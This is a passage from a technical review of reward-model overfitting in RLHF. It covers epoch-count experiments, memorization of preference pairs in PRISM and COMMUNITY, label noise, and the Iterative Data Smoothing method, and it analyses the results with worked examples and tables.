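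Verhoeven and colleagues published training curves that cross several epoch boundaries. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights (here 22.5 million, about 2% of the total). They trained 25 reward models on each of two human preference data sets, PRISM and COMMUNITY, leaving out a different group of users each time. COMMUNITY has 137,000 preference pairs from 45,800 conversation turns.

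Each model trained for three epochs. At the start of each new epoch, the training loss dropped sharply and the gradient norm, which measures the gradient's overall size, rose sharply. The curves were very consistent across the 25 runs. Verhoeven and colleagues continued five runs to ten epochs, and the pattern persisted. They conclude that the models had memorized all the training examples.

The training loss would drop at the start of the second epoch even if the weights hardly changed there, because the model has already trained on the second epoch's first batch but hadn't yet trained on the first epoch's last batch when it computed that batch's loss. In that case, the drop would equal the difference between the model's loss on familiar and unfamiliar examples. The drop is therefore good evidence that the model has memorized something about its training pairs, but it doesn't show that predictions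 on new pairs became worse at that moment.

The jump in gradient norm is harder to explain this way, because a pair that the model already gets right by a large margin produces a small gradient. The jump resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that updates to a click model's dense layers suddenly grew at the start of the second epoch. In click models, held-out AUC fell at the same time. Verhoeven and colleagues' curves show only training loss and gradient norm, so we can't tell from them whether held-out performance also changed abruptly.

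They do report how held-out performance compared between epochs. Both validation loss and validation accuracy were best after one epoch. Accuracy then fell as follows:

| Data set | After 1 epoch | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 65% | 63% |
| COMMUNITY | 72% | 69% |

Verhoeven and colleagues call these differences slight, and in absolute terms they are. But guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the models lost roughly 13% of their advantage over guessing on PRISM and 14% on COMMUNITY. Over the same number of epochs, Li and Lyu's click models lost 18% of their AUC advantage on Avazu and iPinYou, and 41% on LZD. The reward model percentages are rough because the accuracies are rounded, and AUC and pairwise accuracy are different measures. Still, the reward models' loss is closer to the click models' loss on Avazu and iPinYou than it first appears.

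Runs longer than three epochs had "substantially worse validation scores", though the paper gives no figures for them. The three-epoch models were deliberately overtrained to study what reward models memorize.

Two features of the setup limit how far these results apply elsewhere. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies finding that methods like LoRA memorize less than training all the weights, so a reward model might deteriorate more if all its weights were trained. The first epoch also contained some repetition. In COMMUNITY, the user picks the best of four responses, and each pick produces three pairs with the same winner. Unless those pairs share a batch, the model trains on the winning response three times per epoch, much as in Ouyang and colleagues' shuffled data.

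*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also reports a change near epoch boundaries, in a reward model trained on Anthropic's public data set of helpful and harmless responses. Training and validation performance moved almost together in the first epoch, as expected when every training pair is new. Reward scores became noticeably larger at the end of an epoch, around 5,000 and 10,000 updates. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses barely changed, even though the training loss fell. A general rise in scores alone doesn't make the predictions worse, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The paper reports that further training brought no significant improvement, which is a much weaker finding than a collapse in performance.

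### Models that improved in the second epoch

The most detailed evidence against a strict one-epoch rule comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Lambert, whose book describes a single epoch as the most common practice. The paper introduces a harder successor to RewardBench, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The overall score is the average across six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety.

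The reward models were trained for one, two or three epochs, starting from either the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 8B SFT or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. One set of training data, Tulu, has 270,000 comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other, Skywork, has 80,000 comparisons selected from existing data sets.

| Starting model | Training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
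|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

With the two lower learning rates, the score was highest after two epochs in every case. With the highest rate, the score fell by about 3 points per epoch. Elsewhere in the paper, pairs of models with the same listed settings differ by about 1 point, so the gains of 0.3 for Qwen and 1.1 on the Skywork data could be chance. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 on the Tulu data and the fall of 5.8 at the highest rate are less likely to be chance.

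The second epoch may help partly because the first is too short when the learning rate is low. At the lowest rate, two epochs gave about the same score (60.1) as one epoch at three times the rate (60.0). But two epochs at the middle rate reached 63.5, and no one-epoch run on the Tulu data with the Tulu model scored above 60.0. The second epoch therefore seems to have raised the score more than switching among these three rates could have. However, a rate between 0.000003 and 0.00002, which are far apart, might have made one epoch look better.

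Malik and colleagues dropped three-epoch training after this sweep but kept trying both one and two epochs. They then picked the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. If they tried the two lengths equally often, we would expect about nine by chance. So the sweep supports the claim that a second epoch *can* help, but not that developers should generally train for two.

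They also cite several earlier projects that got strong results from two or more epochs, including Skywork-Reward and HelpSteer2, but note that the developers of such models don't discuss experiments behind the number of epochs they chose. They also list HelpSteer2 as an example of one-epoch training. The confusion may arise because some projects train both Bradley–Terry and rating models, for different numbers of epochs.

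*A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports another exception, in less detail. It trained its reward models until accuracy on held-out data stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. For a separate analysis, it trained some models for five epochs and found that held-out accuracy "doesn't go down significantly even at that point". The paper gives no figure for the change, but the result suggests that a second epoch doesn't always ruin a reward model's accuracy.

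### The same model on different tests

Malik and colleagues tested some of their models in several ways, and the results show how much the apparent effect of extra epochs depends on the test. The table compares the models trained at the highest learning rate for one epoch and for three.

| Test | 1 epoch | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| RewardBench | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| RM-Bench | 65.9 | 66.3 |
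| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.2 | 57.5 |
| Choosing the best of 16 responses | 51.5 | 48.0 |
| Training a chatbot | 60.7 | 60.2 |

RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts as RewardBench but changes the style and length of the responses. In PPE's human preference test, the reward model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. PPE's correctness test uses questions with checkable answers.

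On the original RewardBench, training for three epochs appeared to do no harm, or even to help slightly. Results for the same two models on RewardBench 2 and the test of human preferences support the opposite conclusion. This discrepancy can't explain NVIDIA's finding that one epoch was best on RewardBench, since here RewardBench was the test that showed no harm from extra epochs. But it does mean that a single benchmark is a poor basis for a general claim about epochs.

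The last two rows measure how useful the reward models were. In the first test, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model chose one. The three-epoch model chose worse responses. In the second, Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn high rewards, and its average score on a set of standard tasks rose from 54.1 to about 60 with either reward model. This isn't strong evidence that the extra epochs were harmless, because nearly all of their decent reward models produced similar chatbots when the reward model and the chatbot started from related language models and used similar prompts.

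The second epoch looks better in another pair of runs. Malik and colleagues trained a reward model on both data sets together at the lowest learning rate, starting from a version of Tulu that had already been through reinforcement learning. A second epoch raised its RewardBench 2 score from 64.8 to 68.7 and its score for choosing among 16 responses from 51.7 to 52.4. Its accuracy on human preferences and the resulting chatbots' scores barely changed, going from 61.9 to 61.8 and from 59.9 to 59.8.

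### Why loss and accuracy can disagree

A reward model can keep ranking responses equally well while its loss gets much worse. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) define this share for each pair of responses and look for sets of reward models that reproduce it. A single Bradley–Terry model can also represent the share through the difference between its scores for A and B.

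With a margin of m in A's favor, the model predicts A with probability σ(m), and its expected loss on a new person's choice is

−0.73 log σ(m) − 0.27 log σ(−m) = log(1 + e^−m) + 0.27m.

This is lowest when σ(m) = 0.73, which means a margin of about 1. The table shows what happens as the margin grows.

| Score margin | Predicted preference for A | Loss on a training label for A | Expected loss on new labels | Expected accuracy |
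|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.58 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.86 | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 1.62 | 73% |

Preference data often contain only one label for each pair of responses. If the labeler chose A over B, every further pass over the data lowers the training loss by widening the margin between A's reward and B's. If 73% of people prefer A, the expected loss on new labels rises once the margin passes 1. At a margin of 3 it is 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving both responses the same reward. Accuracy doesn't change, because the model still ranks A above B.

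Accuracy changes only when a margin changes sign. This could happen if the one labeler chose B and the model memorized that choice, or if something it memorized from one pair misled it about another. Overconfidence alone therefore can't explain the falls in accuracy that Verhoeven and colleagues found, and their models must also have reversed some correct rankings.

Click models trained on Amazon Electronics showed the same split between ranking and confidence. For reward models, this split means that the worsening validation loss reported by Ouyang and colleagues and the steady accuracy in *A Long Way to Go* could both occur in the same kind of model.

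Which measure matters more depends on how developers use the rewards. Choosing the best of 16 responses depends only on their order, so doubling every reward would make no difference. The chatbot training in *Nemotron-Cascade* subtracts the average reward for a group of responses from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which also cancels out a uniform doubling. But Ouyang and colleagues balance the reward against a fixed penalty for straying from the starting model, so doubling every reward would halve the penalty's relative weight unless they adjusted it. Overfitting is also unlikely to enlarge all the margins equally, so it can affect even methods that don't depend on the overall scale.

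Validation loss isn't a reliable guide to the final chatbot either. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes small reward models, with 44 million parameters, trained for five epochs of 359 updates each. Their validation losses differed slightly but didn't predict which models were vulnerable to overoptimization. The model with the highest loss avoided it, while some with lower losses didn't. Ouyang and colleagues saw a related mismatch when they trained chatbots on written demonstrations, before using any reward model. Validation loss got worse after one epoch, but further training improved human ratings, and they trained for 16 epochs.

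### How sharp is the fall?

Sorting the reports by what they measured removes much of the apparent contradiction.

| Measure | Source | Result of training for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Ouyang and colleagues | Quickly got worse (no figures) |
| Held-out loss | Verhoeven and colleagues | Best after one epoch (no figures) |
| Held-out accuracy | Verhoeven and colleagues | Fell by 2 to 3 points after three epochs |
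| Held-out accuracy | *A Long Way to Go* | No significant fall after five epochs (no figures) |
| Benchmark accuracy, probably RewardBench | *Nemotron-Cascade* | One epoch was best (no figures) |
| RewardBench 2 score | Malik and colleagues | Second epoch added 0.3 to 3.5 points at lower learning rates and cost 2.7 at the highest |
| Unspecified "performance" | *Command A* | Catastrophic collapse (no figures) |

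Held-out loss gets worse after the first epoch, according to both reports that discuss it. The accuracy results are mixed, and in the papers that give numbers, one extra epoch raises or lowers accuracy by a few points. So "reward models overfit after one epoch" is a fair description of their loss but too strong a claim about how well they rank responses.

There is less evidence that the decline is sharp. *Command A* is the only one of these reports that describes a collapse, and it doesn't give the size of the drop. Verhoeven and colleagues found that training loss and gradient norm changed abruptly at the epoch boundary, but they report held-out accuracy only for whole epochs. At the highest learning rate in Malik and colleagues' sweep, the score fell by 2.7 points in the second epoch and 3.1 in the third, which looks more like steady deterioration than a single drop. These results don't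 rule out that held-out loss worsens suddenly early in the second epoch, as it does in click models.

The learning rate is the condition with the best evidence, because Malik and colleagues changed it while keeping the starting model and data the same. But it can't be the whole explanation, because NVIDIA preferred one epoch at a rate of 0.000002, which lies between the two rates at which Malik and colleagues' models gained from a second. NVIDIA's model was about nine times as large, and much of its data came from human annotators instead of GPT-4o. Either difference could make a second epoch less useful, since larger models can memorize more and people may be less consistent than a single AI judge. Nobody has varied model size, type of label and number of epochs together, so it isn't clear which of them matters most.

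## What do reward models memorize without an ID table?

A reward model has no embedding row for a particular prompt or response, but it can still store details of its training examples in the weights that all examples share. Cohere blamed memorization for the second-epoch collapse described in *Command A* but did not say what its models had memorized. OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT suggests that reward models can memorize individual responses. A later study of reward models trained with and without particular users' data links memorization to broader traits, such as which language model wrote a response.

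### Repeated responses within one epoch

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all its comparisons together. Ranking K responses produces K(K−1)/2 comparisons, and each response appears in K−1 of them, so a frog story ranked against eight others could contribute to eight separate updates.

The model sees each comparison only once in that pass, so repeated comparisons can't explain the overfitting, but it sees the same prompt and responses repeatedly. Suppose a labeler ranks nine frog stories from A (best) to I (worst). The eight comparisons between neighbors (A over B, B over C and so on) imply the other 28. A model that has already learned to give story A a high score and story I a low one can predict many of the remaining comparisons without learning what makes a story good. This lowers its training loss but doesn't help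 with new prompts.

To lower the loss by memorizing, the model has to store something that separates the responses, such as a score for each frog story. Memorizing the prompt alone wouldn't work, because raising every story's score equally leaves the margins unchanged. The model could also store a rule for that prompt, such as "short frog stories are better", because the ranking reflects one labeler's taste, which affects all 36 comparisons.

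Ouyang and colleagues stopped the overfitting by putting all of a prompt's comparisons in one batch. The model scores each of the nine stories once, computes the 36 losses from those scores, and averages them for a single update. It therefore makes all its predictions about the stories before any of their labels has changed its weights. This also saves computation, since the model scores 9 responses instead of 72 (two for each comparison).

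Avoiding repetition may explain only part of the improvement. Lambert notes that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A ranking of nine responses contributes 36 comparisons, six times as many as a ranking of four. The number of updates may matter too. A grouped batch of 64 prompts contains up to 2,304 comparisons, so training on shuffled batches of 64 comparisons could take up to 36 times as many updates.

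Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check in *HRLAIF*. They collected nine responses for each prompt and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge them. Their reward model also overfitted easily when they shuffled the pairs, and they adopted the same fix. Unequal rankings are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although ties and pairs of wrong answers would still leave some prompts with fewer usable comparisons. The paper reports no curves or figures, and its result doesn't rule out the extra updates as a cause.

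Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) took the same precaution in *CHEEMS*. They built a Chinese reward model using batches arranged so that no response appeared in more than one. They did this because of the InstructGPT result, which they cited, even though it meant skipping some comparisons.

### Comparing models with and without an example

If a reward model predicts a training pair correctly, it may have memorized the pair, or it may have learned a general rule that covers it. Counterfactual memorization separates these possibilities by comparing models that trained on the pair with models that didn't:

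CM = E[p | pair in training data] − E[p | pair held out].

Here p is the probability a model gives to the user's actual choice, and E is the average over models. If p averages 0.95 with the pair in the training data and 0.60 without it, counterfactual memorization is 0.35. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the models would have predicted the pair well without training on it, so they have memorized little.

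Verhoeven and colleagues measured this by training 25 reward models on each of two data sets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other 5. They kept all of a user's pairs together, because a model could otherwise learn her tastes from her other conversations.

The split holds out all of a user's pairs together, so the measured memorization of one pair includes anything useful the model learned from that user's other pairs. PRISM has about 41 pairs per user and COMMUNITY about 178.

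The models predicted most pairs well whether or not they had trained on them, and strongly memorized pairs were rare. To find out what those pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused a request. They then trained a small neural network to predict memorization from the differences between the two responses' features, along with information about the users and the language models. They used SHAP values, which divide a network's prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each group of features mattered.

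| Group of features | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.45 | Not applicable |
| Strength of the preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The numbers are average contributions to the predicted memorization, ignoring sign, so a larger number means more influence. Together, the features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and about a third on COMMUNITY.

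### Strong preferences

PRISM's users rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a score from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The gap between two ratings shows how strongly the user preferred one response. Reward models predicted the pairs they had trained on better when the gap was wider. For held-out pairs, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. Memorization was therefore greatest for pairs where the user had a clear preference.

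Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation. They argue that an ideal reward model would handle clear-cut pairs with general rules and save memorization for difficult ones. They think the models memorize easy pairs because widening the score margins on them is a safe way to reduce the total loss. But the held-out results suggest that the pairs users found easy weren't much easier for the models. The models may have failed to learn the general rules that would make those pairs easy.

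Similar responses may also be harder to memorize. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, up to four different language models answer the user. In later turns, the user compares two responses from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that these later responses are more alike and get closer ratings than those in the first turn. Responses with close ratings are therefore often similar, and a reward model may struggle to tell them apart even after training on them.

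The training method could also explain part of the pattern on PRISM, because Verhoeven and colleagues included the rating gap in the loss, following an earlier method meant to improve predictions on clear-cut pairs. The COMMUNITY models showed the same pattern without this term in their loss. However, COMMUNITY's users only picked their favorite response, so Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several users had answered, which are uncommon.

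### Which model wrote the response

PRISM contains responses from 21 language models. The reward model isn't given the name of the model that wrote each response, but it can probably infer this from the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell the writing of five chatbots apart, and it was right 97.1% of the time on new texts, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the researchers asked for responses of at most 100 words. PRISM's responses are even shorter, since Kirk and colleagues asked for no more than 50 words, but they probably still contain clues to their source.

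Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. The reward models did badly on held-out pairs where the user had preferred a response from a generally unpopular language model, but much better on such pairs in the training data. They had learned a general preference for certain language models' writing, which carried over to new users, and had memorized exceptions to it.

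Model identity has the largest SHAP value for PRISM, but on its own it explained only 2% of the variation in memorization, compared with 21% for the rating gap. It may matter mainly in combination with other features.

A preference for one model's writing can be reasonable if that model gives better answers. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found signs that this preference is too strong in reward models. They compared scores from five public reward models with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between responses from anonymous chatbots. Chatbots with better ratings generally received higher rewards, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of a small Google model, sometimes scored higher than chatbots that people rated much better.

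The overrated chatbots had all been trained on preferences, so they may have learned a style that reward models score highly. *CHARM* therefore shows that reward models can overrate a particular chatbot, but not that they memorized this bias from their training data.

### Users from the second recruitment wave

Model identity can't explain memorization on COMMUNITY, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. The data set's creators had found that different language models tend to express similar values even though people's values vary widely (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They therefore used one model and a sampling method that made its responses more varied.

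On this data set, user traits mattered more, mainly because of users with at most a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on these users' pairs when the pairs were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics that could explain this. But almost all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. They conclude that the models memorized this trait, which the models must have inferred from the prompts and preferences.

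The evidence for this conclusion is weak because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the data which one matters. About 13% of all users had at most a secondary education and joined in the second wave, while only 2% had that education and joined in the first. Just 1% joined in the second wave with more education.

The models also don't seem to have learned a trait shared by the group. Each one trained on about four-fifths of these users, so learning such a trait should have improved its predictions for the held-out users too, but it predicted their preferences badly. The models may have memorized individual users or pairs within a group whose preferences were hard to predict.

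### Length and refusals

Reward models also learn simple cues that often go with a preferred response, such as greater length. On PRISM, length and complexity had an average influence of 0.36 on predictions for held-out pairs and 0.15 for pairs in the training data. The models relied on these cues even though Kirk and colleagues had limited the length of responses to stop it from influencing preferences.

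Suppose a user asks whether whales are mammals and prefers "Yes" to a full paragraph. A reward model that hasn't trained on this pair is likely to choose the paragraph. After training on it, the model may choose "Yes" here but still favor longer answers to other questions. Verhoeven and colleagues found that in the pairs most strongly memorized from PRISM, the preferred response was often brief and sometimes a single word.

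The models also easily learned to favor responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases where the user preferred a refusal or a response that wasn't in English. Memorizing these exceptions won't help with new prompts, so a chatbot trained against such a reward model could still earn higher rewards by giving longer or more compliant responses than people want.

### How far the results apply

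Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter language model from the same family as the original 1-billion-parameter one, and found nearly the same pattern, with slightly more memorization. This is some evidence that the pattern holds across model sizes, but many developers train much larger reward models. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA could also change what the models memorize.

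The estimates for individual pairs are noisy because only five models were trained without each pair. For example, if the predicted probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 between models, the average of five would have a standard error of about 0.09. This noise matters less for patterns across thousands of pairs.

The results also show only associations. Long responses may differ from short ones in many other ways, and SHAP values explain the small network's predictions, not how the reward model works internally. A stronger test would change one trait at a time and retrain the reward model.

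The analysis covers models trained for three epochs, although held-out accuracy was best after one. Without the same measurements after the first epoch, we can't tell what the models memorized in the later epochs.

### Do these traits work like IDs?

A reward model that recognizes the source of a response can raise or lower the score accordingly, much as a click model uses a handbag's row in its ID table. But PRISM has 68,371 rated responses from 21 models, an average of more than 3,000 per model, whereas an advertised product in Alibaba's sample appears in only 11 examples. Groups of users can also be large, such as the more than 100 COMMUNITY users with at most a secondary education, who together contributed thousands of pairs.

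Each source or group has so many examples that a single label hardly changes what a reward model learns about it. In click models, the closest equivalents are common features such as gender and product category, which Zhang and colleagues could keep without causing the second-epoch fall. Model identity is therefore better described as a shortcut, a pattern that works within the data set but may fail elsewhere. A shortcut can improve accuracy on held-out data from the same source, so learning one wouldn't by itself explain why that accuracy falls after the first epoch.

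An individual response is more like a rare ID. It appears in at most 8 comparisons in InstructGPT's data and 3 in COMMUNITY, so each label can have a large effect on its score. The exceptions in PRISM may also be stored one by one. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for traits that many pairs share, so their analysis isn't designed to detect this kind of memorization. If a reward model had memorized the exact wording of one frog story, the effect would mostly be in the 61% of variation on PRISM that their features don't explain, along with the noise.

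## Do noisy single comparisons explain the overfitting?

Noisy labels explain only part of the overfitting. They can explain why reward models become overconfident when they train for longer, and there is some evidence that removing suspect labels prevents a later fall in accuracy. But noise alone doesn't explain a sudden collapse at the start of the second epoch.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) proposed the noise explanation in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. They argue that the Bradley–Terry loss is badly suited to data in which some responses are rarely compared, because it pushes the model towards complete certainty about those responses based on one or two labels.

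### How often people disagree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among InstructGPT's labelers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a public data set with ratings from several people. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of its examples, after the researchers left out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

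With this much disagreement, a single label is weak evidence. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people chosen at random then make the same choice with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating the share of people who prefer one response to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels for shares between 30% and 70%, depending on the share and the confidence required. Open preference data sets usually have one label per pair.

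### One unlucky label

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 beats either of the others with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Labelers compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the margin. Option 1 wins about 731 of them, so the loss is lowest at a margin of log(731/269), which is 1.0.

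The single comparison between options 1 and 3 has no such balance. If option 1 wins, the loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₃), which keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best fit is an infinite margin. If option 3 wins (probability 0.27), the best fit is an infinite margin in the other direction. The fitted model then ranks option 3 above option 1, and a policy trained against it would choose an option worth 0 over one worth 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore attribute both overfitting and overoptimization to the same noisy label.

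Even a correct label leads to overconfidence. At a margin of 10, the expected loss on a new comparison of options 1 and 3 is 2.7 if the margin favors the better option and 7.3 if it favors the worse one. At the true margin, the expected loss is 0.58.

### What the theorem proves

Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem based on this example. For any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's expected loss exceeds that of the true rewards by any chosen amount. The 0.09 comes from multiplying the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once (at least 0.36) by the chance that its label is wrong (at least 0.26). As the number of options grows, the chance that at least one pair appears only once and is mislabeled approaches 1.

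The theorem assumes that each option has its own reward, with no limit on its size, and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. It also assumes that the rare pair makes up 1/n of the comparisons, so the pair becomes rarer as the data grow. If its share stayed fixed, more data would bring more labels for it, and the fitted rewards would converge to the true ones.

The size of the effect depends on the last condition. If new comparisons follow the same frequencies as the training data, options 1 and 3 are compared once in 1,001 comparisons, so a margin of 10 in the wrong direction raises the average loss by only 0.007. Raising it by 1 would take a margin of about 1,370. The increase in the theorem is unlimited only because the fitted margin is infinite. At realistic margins, the average loss would rise visibly only if many pairs were rarely compared, as they are in real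 preference data.

### Why stopping early helps

Zhu and colleagues also prove that if training starts with equal rewards and stops after one gradient step on the whole data set, each option's reward changes in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example with the unlucky label, that difference is 461 for option 1, 1 for option 3 and −462 for option 2. Option 1 ranks first despite the wrong label because one comparison can't move option 3's reward very far.

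This protection also distorts the rewards. Options 2 and 3 are equally good but now have very different rewards, and an option that won 510 of 1,000 comparisons would outrank one that won all 10 of its own. The theorem also covers only a single update, whereas InstructGPT's reward model took about 520 updates in its one epoch. The theorem supports the general idea that stopping early limits the influence of rare comparisons, but it doesn't show that training should stop at the end of the first epoch.

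### Iterative Data Smoothing

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, Iterative Data Smoothing, changes the labels during training.

1. Give every recorded choice a label of y = 1.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Let p be the model's probability for the recorded choice, and replace y with (1 − β)y + βp. The number β sets how quickly the labels move towards the model's predictions.
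4. Go back to step 2 with the new labels.

The value of β used for language models was 0.7. If the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, its label becomes 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.72, so the target margin is 0.94 instead of infinity. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 0.2, the label becomes 0.44, which slightly favors the other response.

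The method relies on the model learning common pairs faster than rare ones. It learns a common pair before the labels have changed much, but the label on a rare pair weakens before the reward margin can grow.

A simple case shows how the race ends. Take a pair whose responses appear in no other comparison, and let w be the share of its comparisons that the first response won. Let ȳ be the average label in favor of that response, and m its score margin. In small steps, the margin changes at a rate a(ȳ − σ(m)) and the average label at a rate β(σ(m) − ȳ). The quantity ȳ + (β/a)m therefore never changes. It starts at w, and training settles when ȳ = σ(m), so the final margin satisfies

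σ(m) + (β/a)m = w.

For a pair compared once, w = 1. With fixed labels, β = 0 and the margin has to be infinite. If β/a = 1, the margin settles at 0.40, a predicted preference of 60%. The margin of a pair compared a thousand times updates a thousand times faster, so β/a = 0.001. With w = 0.731, it settles at 0.995, close to the true value of 1.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that with very long training the rewards would all become equal, so the method would work only if training stopped before then. But their equations appear to use one label value for comparisons that went in opposite directions, while the algorithm updates each label separately. With separate labels, the calculation above applies and the margins don't vanish.

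### Tests of the method

Zhu and colleagues first simulated the problem with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons. Ordinary training overfitted, while the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing fell and then levelled off. They used one random seed, and their test loss weighted every pair equally, so rare pairs counted far more than they did in training.

They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from Anthropic's public data set. They scored the responses with a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data set, then drew each label at random from that model's Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of using human labels. This gave them a known true reward to test against.

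The reward model began to overfit after one to two epochs of ordinary training, but its test loss kept falling under Iterative Data Smoothing. The researchers also trained a 125-million-parameter chatbot against each kind of reward model. The chatbot's true reward started to decline within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one.

These results show that reward models can overfit early even when all labels come from one consistent source with random noise. They don't show that the noise is the cause, because there was no matching run with noiseless labels. The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit. At the end of each epoch, the researchers went back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which by itself helps keep the loss curve from rising. They added this step because bad labels in one epoch could damage the model,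 and they don't say whether they also used it in ordinary training.

On a second data set, of Reddit post summaries, ordinary training did not significantly reduce test accuracy, although the resulting chatbots still differed clearly. A variant of the method with better theoretical guarantees did worse in preliminary experiments and also overfitted. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that results about unlimited data may have little bearing on practice.

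### The effect of one extra pass

Training would reach an infinite margin only after an unlimited number of passes, so the one-epoch limit depends on how far the second pass moves the margin.

Suppose a table stores a separate reward for every response, and each pair has one label. The margin m is the chosen response's reward minus the other's, and each pass widens it by the prediction error, 1 − σ(m). If 73% of people favor one response in each pair, a new person disagrees with the recorded choice 39% of the time. The expected loss on the new person's choice is then log(1 + e^−m) + 0.39m.

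| Passes | Margin for the recorded choice | Expected loss on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 4.59 | 1.81 |

In this example, one pass is best, and the second undoes the gain from the first. So noisy labels can make one epoch the right amount of training without anything special happening at the epoch boundary.

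But the best number of passes depends entirely on the size of the updates. If each update were a tenth as large, the loss would keep falling for about ten passes. This fits Malik and colleagues' experiments, where a second epoch helped at low learning rates and hurt at the highest one. Performance also declines gradually, because each pass moves the margin less than the one before. A collapse like the one in *Command A* would need another cause.

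Real reward models also fail to fit many of the labels they train on. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* describes ten reward models trained on the same comparisons in different random orders. After training, their average margin still favored the response that the labeler had rejected in about a quarter of those comparisons.

### Responses that share features

The three-option example has a second weakness as a model of language models. It stores each option's reward separately, in effect as a table, so a label for one option gives no information about an option that no one has compared. In real preference data, nearly every response is new. A table would learn nothing useful from such data, yet reward models predict preferences on new prompts well above chance.

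In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and arranged them into 300,000 pairs, using each response only once. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled the pairs. In the noisy version, they drew the labels at random from the model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. They then trained smaller reward models on the pairs for one pass and used them to select responses to 128 new prompts.

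Each response appeared only once and a third of the labels were wrong, but more comparisons still led to better selections. The improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without noise. The models must have learned features that many responses share, so errors in individual labels partly cancelled out. Aouad and colleagues trained for only one pass, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain after a second.

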